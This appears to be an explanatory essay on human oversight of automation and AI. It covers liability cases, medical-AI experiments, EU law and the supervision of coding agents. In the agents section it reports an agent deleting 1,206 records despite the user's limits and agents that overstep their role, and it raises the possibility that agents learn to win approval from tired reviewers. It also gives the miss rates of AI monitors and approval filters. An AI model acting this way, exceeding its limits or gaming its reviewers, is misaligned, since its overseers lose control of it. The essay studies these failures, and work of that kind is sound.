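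One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

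Aviation rules also place responsibility on the pilot. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even if the autopilot flies it most of the way. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to regain control, only the pilot is considered to have failed.

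Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation. A human in the loop is more exposed to blame than those operators were, because their job is to catch the machine's errors.

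### Uber's safety driver

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was a human on the loop who was supposed to watch the road and brake if the software failed.

According to Elish, Uber's software misidentified Herzberg, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. That braking system would probably have stopped the car in time. But within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was unlikely to be at fault and that Vasquez might face charges.

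The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

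The moral crumple zone fits this case only partly. Vasquez had a brake pedal and could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching for rare failures for long periods, and had stopped sending a second person in the car to share the work. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

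### Tesla's share of the blame

In the Florida case *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

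The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had misled them about what it could do. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the system's control of the car's speed. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible.

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned Tesla 33% of the blame for the crash, so Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million. The other $200 million of the $243 million total was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant.

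The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, the Chamber and other business groups argued that the verdict would force carmakers to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that such a large punishment has no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million,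 based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

If the court reduces only the punitive damages, the 33% finding will stand. The case would then be an example of a provider paying for how it designed and described the human's role, even though the human performed that role badly. But few juries decide such cases, because Tesla usually settles. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a Model S that had hit a fire engine with Autopilot on. The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Tesla's public claims about Autopilot, including its name, were fraudulent.

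### The doctor's double bind

A doctor could be liable for following wrong AI advice without questioning it, or for rejecting correct advice. Nobody knows in advance whether the advice is correct, so either choice carries some legal risk.

Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a cancer patient for whom an AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

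Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with new American participants and with German doctors. Their opinions matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judges appoint. The average ratings were:

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
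| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

All three groups were hardest on doctors who rejected advice to give standard care. Doctors got no credit for rejecting unusual advice, even though they then gave the standard dose. So the fear that the law would discourage doctors from using AI seems exaggerated. A more worrying possibility for oversight is that the law may discourage them from overriding the AI.

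The penalty for rejecting standard advice was 0.7 points in the later American study, compared with 1.9 in the earlier study. Attitudes may have changed, but the studies also screened out different shares of their participants, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

A radiologist looks worse for missing a problem that an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a problem on a scan. In a case about a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned. The share was nearly 75% when an AI had found the bleed and 50% when the AI had also missed it. It fell to a third when the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong.

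These reactions give radiologists a reason to go along with an AI's warnings. Suppose a radiologist is 95% sure that a warning is false. If she dismisses it and is wrong, jurors may treat her more harshly than if the hospital had never bought the AI. If she orders another scan, she is unlikely to be sued, but 95 in 100 such patients will be scanned unnecessarily. Those extra scans may be worthwhile for a possible brain bleed, but for a less dangerous condition they could cause a lot of anxiety and expense for very little benefit.

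Jurors may judge a radiologist less harshly for the same mistake if the radiologist also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In an experiment with 282 people, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. The figure was 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Hospitals may therefore have a legal reason to require a first reading without the AI, a form of cognitive forcing, whether or not it helps their radiologists catch more errors.

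Participants in these experiments read short summaries. They didn't hear competing experts or debate a verdict with other jurors, and most real malpractice cases settle before trial, so the percentages are poor predictions of how often doctors would lose in court, though the differences between scenarios are more informative.

The experiments also start from cases where the patient has already been harmed. A doctor's risk of being found liable is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of liability if harm occurs. Suppose a doctor thinks that following the AI carries a 20% risk of serious harm and overriding it carries a 5% risk. If harm occurs, jurors would find against her 50% of the time if she had followed the AI and 75% of the time if she had overridden it. Her risk of liability is then 10% if she follows the AI and 3.75% if she overrides it. The legal pressure to agree with the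 AI therefore matters most when the doctor is unsure, and much less when she has strong evidence that the AI is wrong.

### Clinicians who sign insurance denials

Some American states require a clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses to pay for care. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool, may deny, delay or change care because it isn't medically necessary. An Arizona law, effective from July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

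These laws give patients a licensed professional whose decision they can challenge. But neither sets a minimum time for the review, so an insurer could try to comply with very short reviews like those ProPublica reported at Cigna. Arizona requires independent judgment, which makes such short reviews harder to defend if someone can find out how long the doctor spent on the file.

A promise of human review can also create liability for the company that makes it. In 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, claiming that it had used an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for nursing facility care against the advice of the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that the company had broken its contract. UnitedHealth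 had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, and had not mentioned AI. The judge did not rule on whether the company had kept that promise.

The families also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. This suggests that the original reviews missed some obvious mistakes, and that appeals can correct very few of them. It doesn't prove that 90% of all denials were wrong, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

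### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union has made it easier to claim compensation from providers. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

The patient with the missed bleed would have to prove that the AI tool was defective and caused the damage, but not that the provider had been careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the provider refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows that this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Providers can be liable for harmful updates and for failing to supply updates needed to keep a product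 safe, which could give them a stronger reason to deal with model drift.

The directive is especially important for human oversight because a provider can't reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that someone else was also at fault. Suppose the patient's losses are €1 million, and the provider was one third to blame and the radiologist two thirds. The provider would owe about €333,000 under the approach in the Florida case. Under the directive, the patient can claim the full €1 million from the provider, which can then try to recover some of it from the radiologist or hospital.

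However, the directive covers only certain harms, mainly death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It doesn't cover a wrongly refused loan or benefit, or discrimination or a privacy breach by itself. The worker whose employer learned about her chemotherapy would need another kind of claim unless the disclosure had made her psychologically ill.

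The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over harm caused by someone's fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that the directive would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. People harmed by a deployer's careless oversight must therefore rely mostly on national law.

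Even this proposal would have done little for many people harmed by reviewed decisions. Its preamble said there was no need to cover cases in which an AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision, because the harm could be traced to that person. This assumes that using AI doesn't make it harder to prove why a reviewer made a mistake. That seems too optimistic, because people often follow an AI without realising it.

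### Human-washing

Human review can also make people less inclined to question a decision. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm and had the final say. In the abstract of a 2026 talk on these experiments, given under the same title, Hermstrüwer adds that the human judge's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief.

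Participants thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. Adding a human reviewer, even one who barely looked at the case, removed this difference among White and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing", the use of token human oversight to make a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Suppose a court's algorithm wrongly recommends detention for 100 people, and a judge who spends a few seconds on each file approves every recommendation. The review keeps none of them out of jail, but the public may now think the process is as fair as an ordinary hearing. The experiments measured opinions, not whether people appeal, so it's uncertain how much human-washing would reduce challenges to bad decisions.

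Courts and agencies can make automated decisions seem fairer in more useful ways than by adding a brief human review. In earlier experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that giving people a hearing before an AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret both narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that sufficiently individual reasons largely closed it. Unlike a brief review that people never see, a hearing or a set of reasons at least gives them a chance to point out a mistake, provided the reasons are the real ones.

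### Responsibility without control

There are good reasons to name a responsible person. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A named reviewer also gives the affected person someone to contact and a court a witness who can describe what they checked and how long they had. That testimony could reveal that an employer made proper review impossible.

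Accountability can't make reviewers more careful if they have no time to check a decision or no power to change it. A radiologist with 30 seconds per scan may just agree with the AI more often, since that seems easier to defend.

Making the reviewer pay can also leave the cause of the errors unfixed. Suppose a flaw in a scanning tool causes 40 missed bleeds a year across many hospitals, with average losses of $500,000 each, and the provider could fix it for $1 million. If radiologists and their insurers pay the full $20 million, the provider has little financial reason to fix the flaw unless hospitals discover the pattern and complain. If the provider has to pay even a tenth of the losses, the repair pays for itself within a year. No individual radiologist could have fixed the tool, and most would see too few of the missed bleeds to notice the flaw.

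The same reasoning applies to a hospital that saves money by giving its radiologists too many scans, or an agency that buys a bad fraud score. Ben Green has proposed requiring agencies to justify their oversight arrangements before they use an algorithm. Without that requirement, a caseworker's signature can protect the managers who chose the system and set the workload, even though they had far more power than the caseworker to prevent the harm.

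## Can people supervise AI agents action by action?

Most of the reviewers discussed so far judged one output at a time, such as a fraud score or a scan. An AI agent takes a series of actions to reach a goal, such as running code, sending messages and changing records. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking certain actions. The user is then in the loop for each of those actions and may be held responsible for all of them.

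### What changes when the AI acts

The most obvious change with agents is that people have more to review. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Even a simple question can produce a long record. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a team of five agents that was asked which two US presidents' birth cities are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

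One error can also lead to others. Suppose a benefits agency asks an agent to close the claims of people who have moved abroad, and the agent wrongly treats a blank address as a foreign one. It closes the claim, stops the payment and writes to the claimant. A caseworker who checks the letter will find that it matches the closed claim, because the mistake was in how the agent read the address. If each action has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 10 actions has a 90% chance of having no mistakes, but a chain of 100 has only a 37% chance. Agents fix some of their own mistakes, so real chains may do better.

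Checking the final result isn't always enough. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the results passed the laboratory's test. With different flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

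Some actions also can't be undone. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how an agent from the software company Replit deleted 1,206 records, although the user had written key limits in capital letters. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, often without information about what happened afterwards.

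### How many actions can one person check?

Suppose agents propose 400 actions an hour and a careful check takes 45 seconds. One reviewer can check 80 actions an hour, or 20%. If the reviewer picks actions at random and catches 60% of the harmful ones they see, they stop 12% of all harmful actions (0.2 × 0.6). A reviewer who tried to check all 400 would have nine seconds for each. Five reviewers could check everything carefully, but they would still miss 40% of the harmful actions.

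A cheaper improvement is to rank the actions by risk and check the 80 riskiest. The result then follows from this formula:

share of harmful actions stopped = share that reaches the reviewer × catch rate

| Share of harmful actions ranked in the top 80 | Share of harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|
| 20% (no better than chance) | 12% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 60% |

Even with a perfect ranking, the share of harmful actions caught can't exceed the reviewer's own catch rate, and a harmful action with a low rank goes ahead without review. Ranking should work well for actions that look dangerous, such as deleting a database. It may not help with the blank addresses, because closing a claim is routine.

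Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast AI filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, though the second figure comes from only 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, the filter would flag about 34 harmless actions among the 400. A reviewer who checked every flagged action and caught 60% of the harmful ones among them would stop 56% of all harmful actions.

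Blocking every action the filter flagged would stop 93% of the harmful ones. The reviewer therefore helps by letting through the 34 harmless actions that were flagged, but each harmful action they approve by mistake makes the system less safe than the filter alone. Anthropic uses a second, slower AI check for this job, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

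### How developers supervise agents

Software developers were the first to use agents heavily, so most of the evidence is about them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and 16 used agents several times a week.

The developers began overseeing the agent before it did anything. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and some drafted plans with it or split large tasks into pieces that were easier to check. They rarely watched it work. They talked most about reviewing the code afterwards, and some felt they had to review all of it again whenever the agent fixed something. How closely they checked depended on the project. One developer approved every line of code for serious products, while another was happy to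 let the agent "run wild" on a demo.

The developers also took shortcuts. Some judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. When they didn't know a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent, although that is when they were least able to catch its mistakes. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. The agents' agreement may not be good evidence that their work was correct, because language models often made the same errors in Zöller and colleagues' study of medical diagnoses.

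Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The developers interviewed worked mostly at well-funded companies and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Supervising longer tasks is probably harder.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested whether 36 people would notice when an agent's work needed a closer look. They did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that didn't show. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

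Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without checking them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This matters because an agent can expose a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger was not enough to make them check, perhaps because people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

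### What a 97% approval rate means

People who see many requests can stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's post about the filter reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%, but also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

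As with the Polish clerks who rarely overrode their software, a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because nearly all the actions may have been fine. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do limited damage, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a second AI decides on these requests. In the paper's illustration from OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. The second AI, which doesn't get tired of reviewing requests, still approved 713 of them (99%) and refused 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of the refused cases, so a person had to deal with only 3.

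To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers caught 143 of the dangerous requests (13.6%). They caught about 17% of those that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, which fits approval fatigue.

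Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Of the 116 it let through, the testers caught 6. Requiring both the check and the person to approve each command would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%, but would also have interrupted people throughout the session.

Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic approval the default for many users in August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the gap is so large that somewhat more care would probably not have closed it. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions that make high-stakes changes to systems in use.

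Approvals also fail outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request left out information the user needed, for instance by showing a command but not its effect on the files, and training users to concentrate wouldn't fix that.

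Experienced users let agents do more without approval. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in over 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of Claude's turns to around 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

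Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, not as giving up on supervision. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more help.

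### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". According to the paper, agents produce more material than people can follow, so people start approving actions they don't understand. Because the agents do the work, people also lose the practice and situational awareness they would need to step in. If companies then treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

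The claim that people struggle to keep up rests partly on evidence about AI agents, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers' own accounts of fatigue, and Anthropic's planted commands.

The claim that people lose their abilities over time rests mainly on older automation, such as the industrial plants Bainbridge wrote about, and on studies of other AI tools. One of these studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't show that developers get worse at catching an agent's errors. Some of the interviewed developers did find it hard to change code they hadn't written, but a single interview can't show a decline.

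Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as potential. They support it with research on chatbots, including a finding that people prefer models that flatter them, but they don't measure it in agents.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. The higher interruption rate among experienced users gives the objection some support. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant errors for the same people over many months and see whether the share they catch falls relative to people who don't use agents.

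### Fewer approvals, or a different job?

Even if people's abilities don't decline, there is a strong case for asking them to approve fewer, more consequential actions. OpenAI (2026) reports doing this in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, where low-risk everyday actions go ahead and higher-risk ones stop for review. If 0.8% of the 400 actions an hour are irreversible, a reviewer who checks only those has about three to consider. They could spend ten minutes on each and have half an hour left. Having so few requests should also reduce approval fatigue.

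The agency would still have to decide which actions are serious enough to need a person's approval. A rule that covers only irreversible actions would let the agent close a claim without asking, because the agency can reopen it. But if the agent closes a claim wrongly, the claimant may miss the rent before the agency reopens it.

People may also be more useful in planning than in approving actions. Anthropic reports that people in Claude Code sessions made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A caseworker who reads the agent's plan could ask how the agent will tell who has moved abroad. Asking this once could prevent every wrong closure, whereas a caseworker approving closures one by one would have to notice the problem each time.

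An agent can carry out a good plan incorrectly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one action, while a person who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

Rules written in advance can also fail to stop an agent from overstepping its role. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked fewer oversteps than approving each action or letting an AI decide did. Approval was also unreliable, since people had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

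The other alternative is to let the agent work and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, and shouldn't require human approval of every action. This policy would suit Anthropic, which sells agents, but its usage data and the test with planted commands both suggest that requiring approval of every action adds little safety.

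Stopping an agent only helps if somebody notices the problem in time, and the developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work. The agency could make the agent pause after the first ten closures, so that a caseworker can phone those claimants before it continues. This would limit the blank-address mistake to ten people. A pause like this wouldn't help with a command that deletes the whole database at once, so somebody has to check that command before it runs.

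## What makes human oversight more effective?

Pausing an agent after its first ten closures helps only if the caseworker who checks them can reverse a closure, has enough information to recognise a wrong one, stays attentive and wants to get it right. These requirements roughly match the four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024): causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

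Causal power means that the reviewer can change the outcome. Reviewers lack it if the stop button is broken or their office ignores their objections. Epistemic access means knowing enough to see that something is wrong and how to fix it. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars for hours while nothing happens may lose this ability through no fault of their own. Fitting intentions mean that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions software could have enough power, knowledge and self-control for the job, and use them to overturn high rankings for applicants of colour.

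Sterz and colleagues also argue that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent it. On this view, a reviewer with four seconds per file can't do the job and isn't to blame for failing at it. People in a similar position seem to feel the same way. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the drone's crash than those who had one.

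The four conditions are more useful for identifying what a reviewer lacks than for proving that oversight works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, and often the only way to find out is to count the errors that reviewers catch. But the conditions help an agency choose a remedy. For example, better explanations won't help a caseworker who can't change the result.

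### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to stop reviewers from adopting the AI's answer before they have thought about the case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

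In the ordinary versions of the program, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Three other versions used cognitive forcing. One made participants answer before they saw the suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button. The three worked about equally well. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient to remove.

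| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanations | 56% | 8% |
| AI with explanations and cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but participants still did much worse than people who never saw the AI's suggestion.

Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have added almost 5 points overall. The difference suggests that participants also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. Cognitive forcing may therefore have made them more suspicious without making them much better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. An agency might still want cognitive forcing if accepting a wrong output does far more harm than rejecting a correct one.

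Participants found the versions with cognitive forcing more complex, though not more mentally demanding, and they tended to correct more of the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system less. For the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the benefit was clear only among people who enjoy hard thinking. A 30-second wait per file would add half an hour to the day of a caseworker who handles 60 files a day, and many caseworkers would probably skip it if they could.

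The medical evidence is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier studies in which checklists and pauses during diagnosis improved doctors' accuracy more than teaching them about bias did. But in the later heart-sound experiment, judging first did not protect doctors from a failing AI. Sánchez adds that training against cognitive bias has had inconsistent results, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as bias does. Judging first won't help doctors catch more errors if they can't tell a normal heart sound from an abnormal one.

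Even if recording first judgments doesn't raise the catch rate, the agency can use them to measure how accurate its staff are without the AI and to find the cases where they do better than the AI.

### Sending people the right cases

An agency can use that information for deferral, in which the AI decides some cases and a set rule sends the rest to a person. The basic rule sends a case to a person only if the person will probably handle it better than the AI.

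Suppose an AI is right on 98% of 8,000 routine cases and 75% of 2,000 unusual ones, while people are right on 90% of the routine cases and 88% of the unusual ones. The AI alone gets 9,340 of the 10,000 cases right, or 93.4%. People alone get 8,960 right, or 89.6%. If the AI decides the routine cases and people decide the unusual ones, the total rises to 9,600, or 96.0%.

In this example, deferring 2,000 cases to people produces 260 more correct decisions, or about one for every eight cases they handle. If each case takes 15 minutes, each additional correct decision takes about two hours of work. That is little work if the alternative is wrongly stopping somebody's benefits.

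Unusual cases are hard to identify. The rule usually relies on the AI's own confidence, which can be wrong. Suppose the AI is overconfident in half of the unusual cases, decides those itself, and sends people 1,000 routine cases instead. Accuracy falls to 93.9%, which removes most of the benefit. If the AI's confidence doesn't help identify unusual cases and it sends people 2,000 cases at random, accuracy falls to 92.6%, which is worse than using the AI alone.

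An overconfident AI also makes more errors that reviewers never see. It makes 160 errors in the cases it keeps if it sorts perfectly, and 390 if it keeps half of the unusual cases. The agency therefore still has to audit a random sample of the AI's decisions. It also has to comply with the rules on solely automated decisions, since nobody reviews most of the cases.

Sterz and colleagues describe a more refined kind of deferral. The AI produces a set of possible answers that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The AI decides if the set has only one answer, and a person picks from the set if it has several. On some tasks this has led to more accurate decisions than letting people pick any answer. But up to 5% of the sets may leave out the right answer, and the person can't add it. The 95% is also an average over cases like those the developers used to set up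 the system, so it may no longer hold once the model drifts.

*AutoAnalysis*, the follow-up to the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, also found better results in studies that gave people and AI different parts of a task, but a randomised trial is better evidence.

### One radiologist or two

The strongest field result for a planned division of work comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the final results of a trial with 105,934 women. The trial compared AI-supported screening with the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram.

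In the AI group, software gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms.

According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a single radiologist read about 90% of the examinations in the AI group. If two radiologists read the other 10%, every 100 examinations require about 110 readings instead of 200. That is about 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction measured in an earlier analysis of the trial.

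ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the number of cancers behind the main results:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

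Radiologists with AI thus found a larger share of the cancers, with little more than half the readings and no more false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers, which appear between screenings, would become more than 20% more common, and they did not. The 12% drop in ecancer's report is less certain, because the true effect could be anything from a 35% drop to an 18% rise.

The 80.5% should also be interpreted with care. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have contained about the same number with cancer, but doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the 65 additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, in which case finding them early could save lives. Some might never have caused any harm, and treating those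 women did not benefit them. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

The result doesn't contradict the small eye-tracking study in which readers missed many cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Radiologists in the Swedish trial may have made the same mistake, but the trial suggests that the AI's help outweighed it. These radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial used one AI system in one country, so less experienced readers elsewhere might not do as well.

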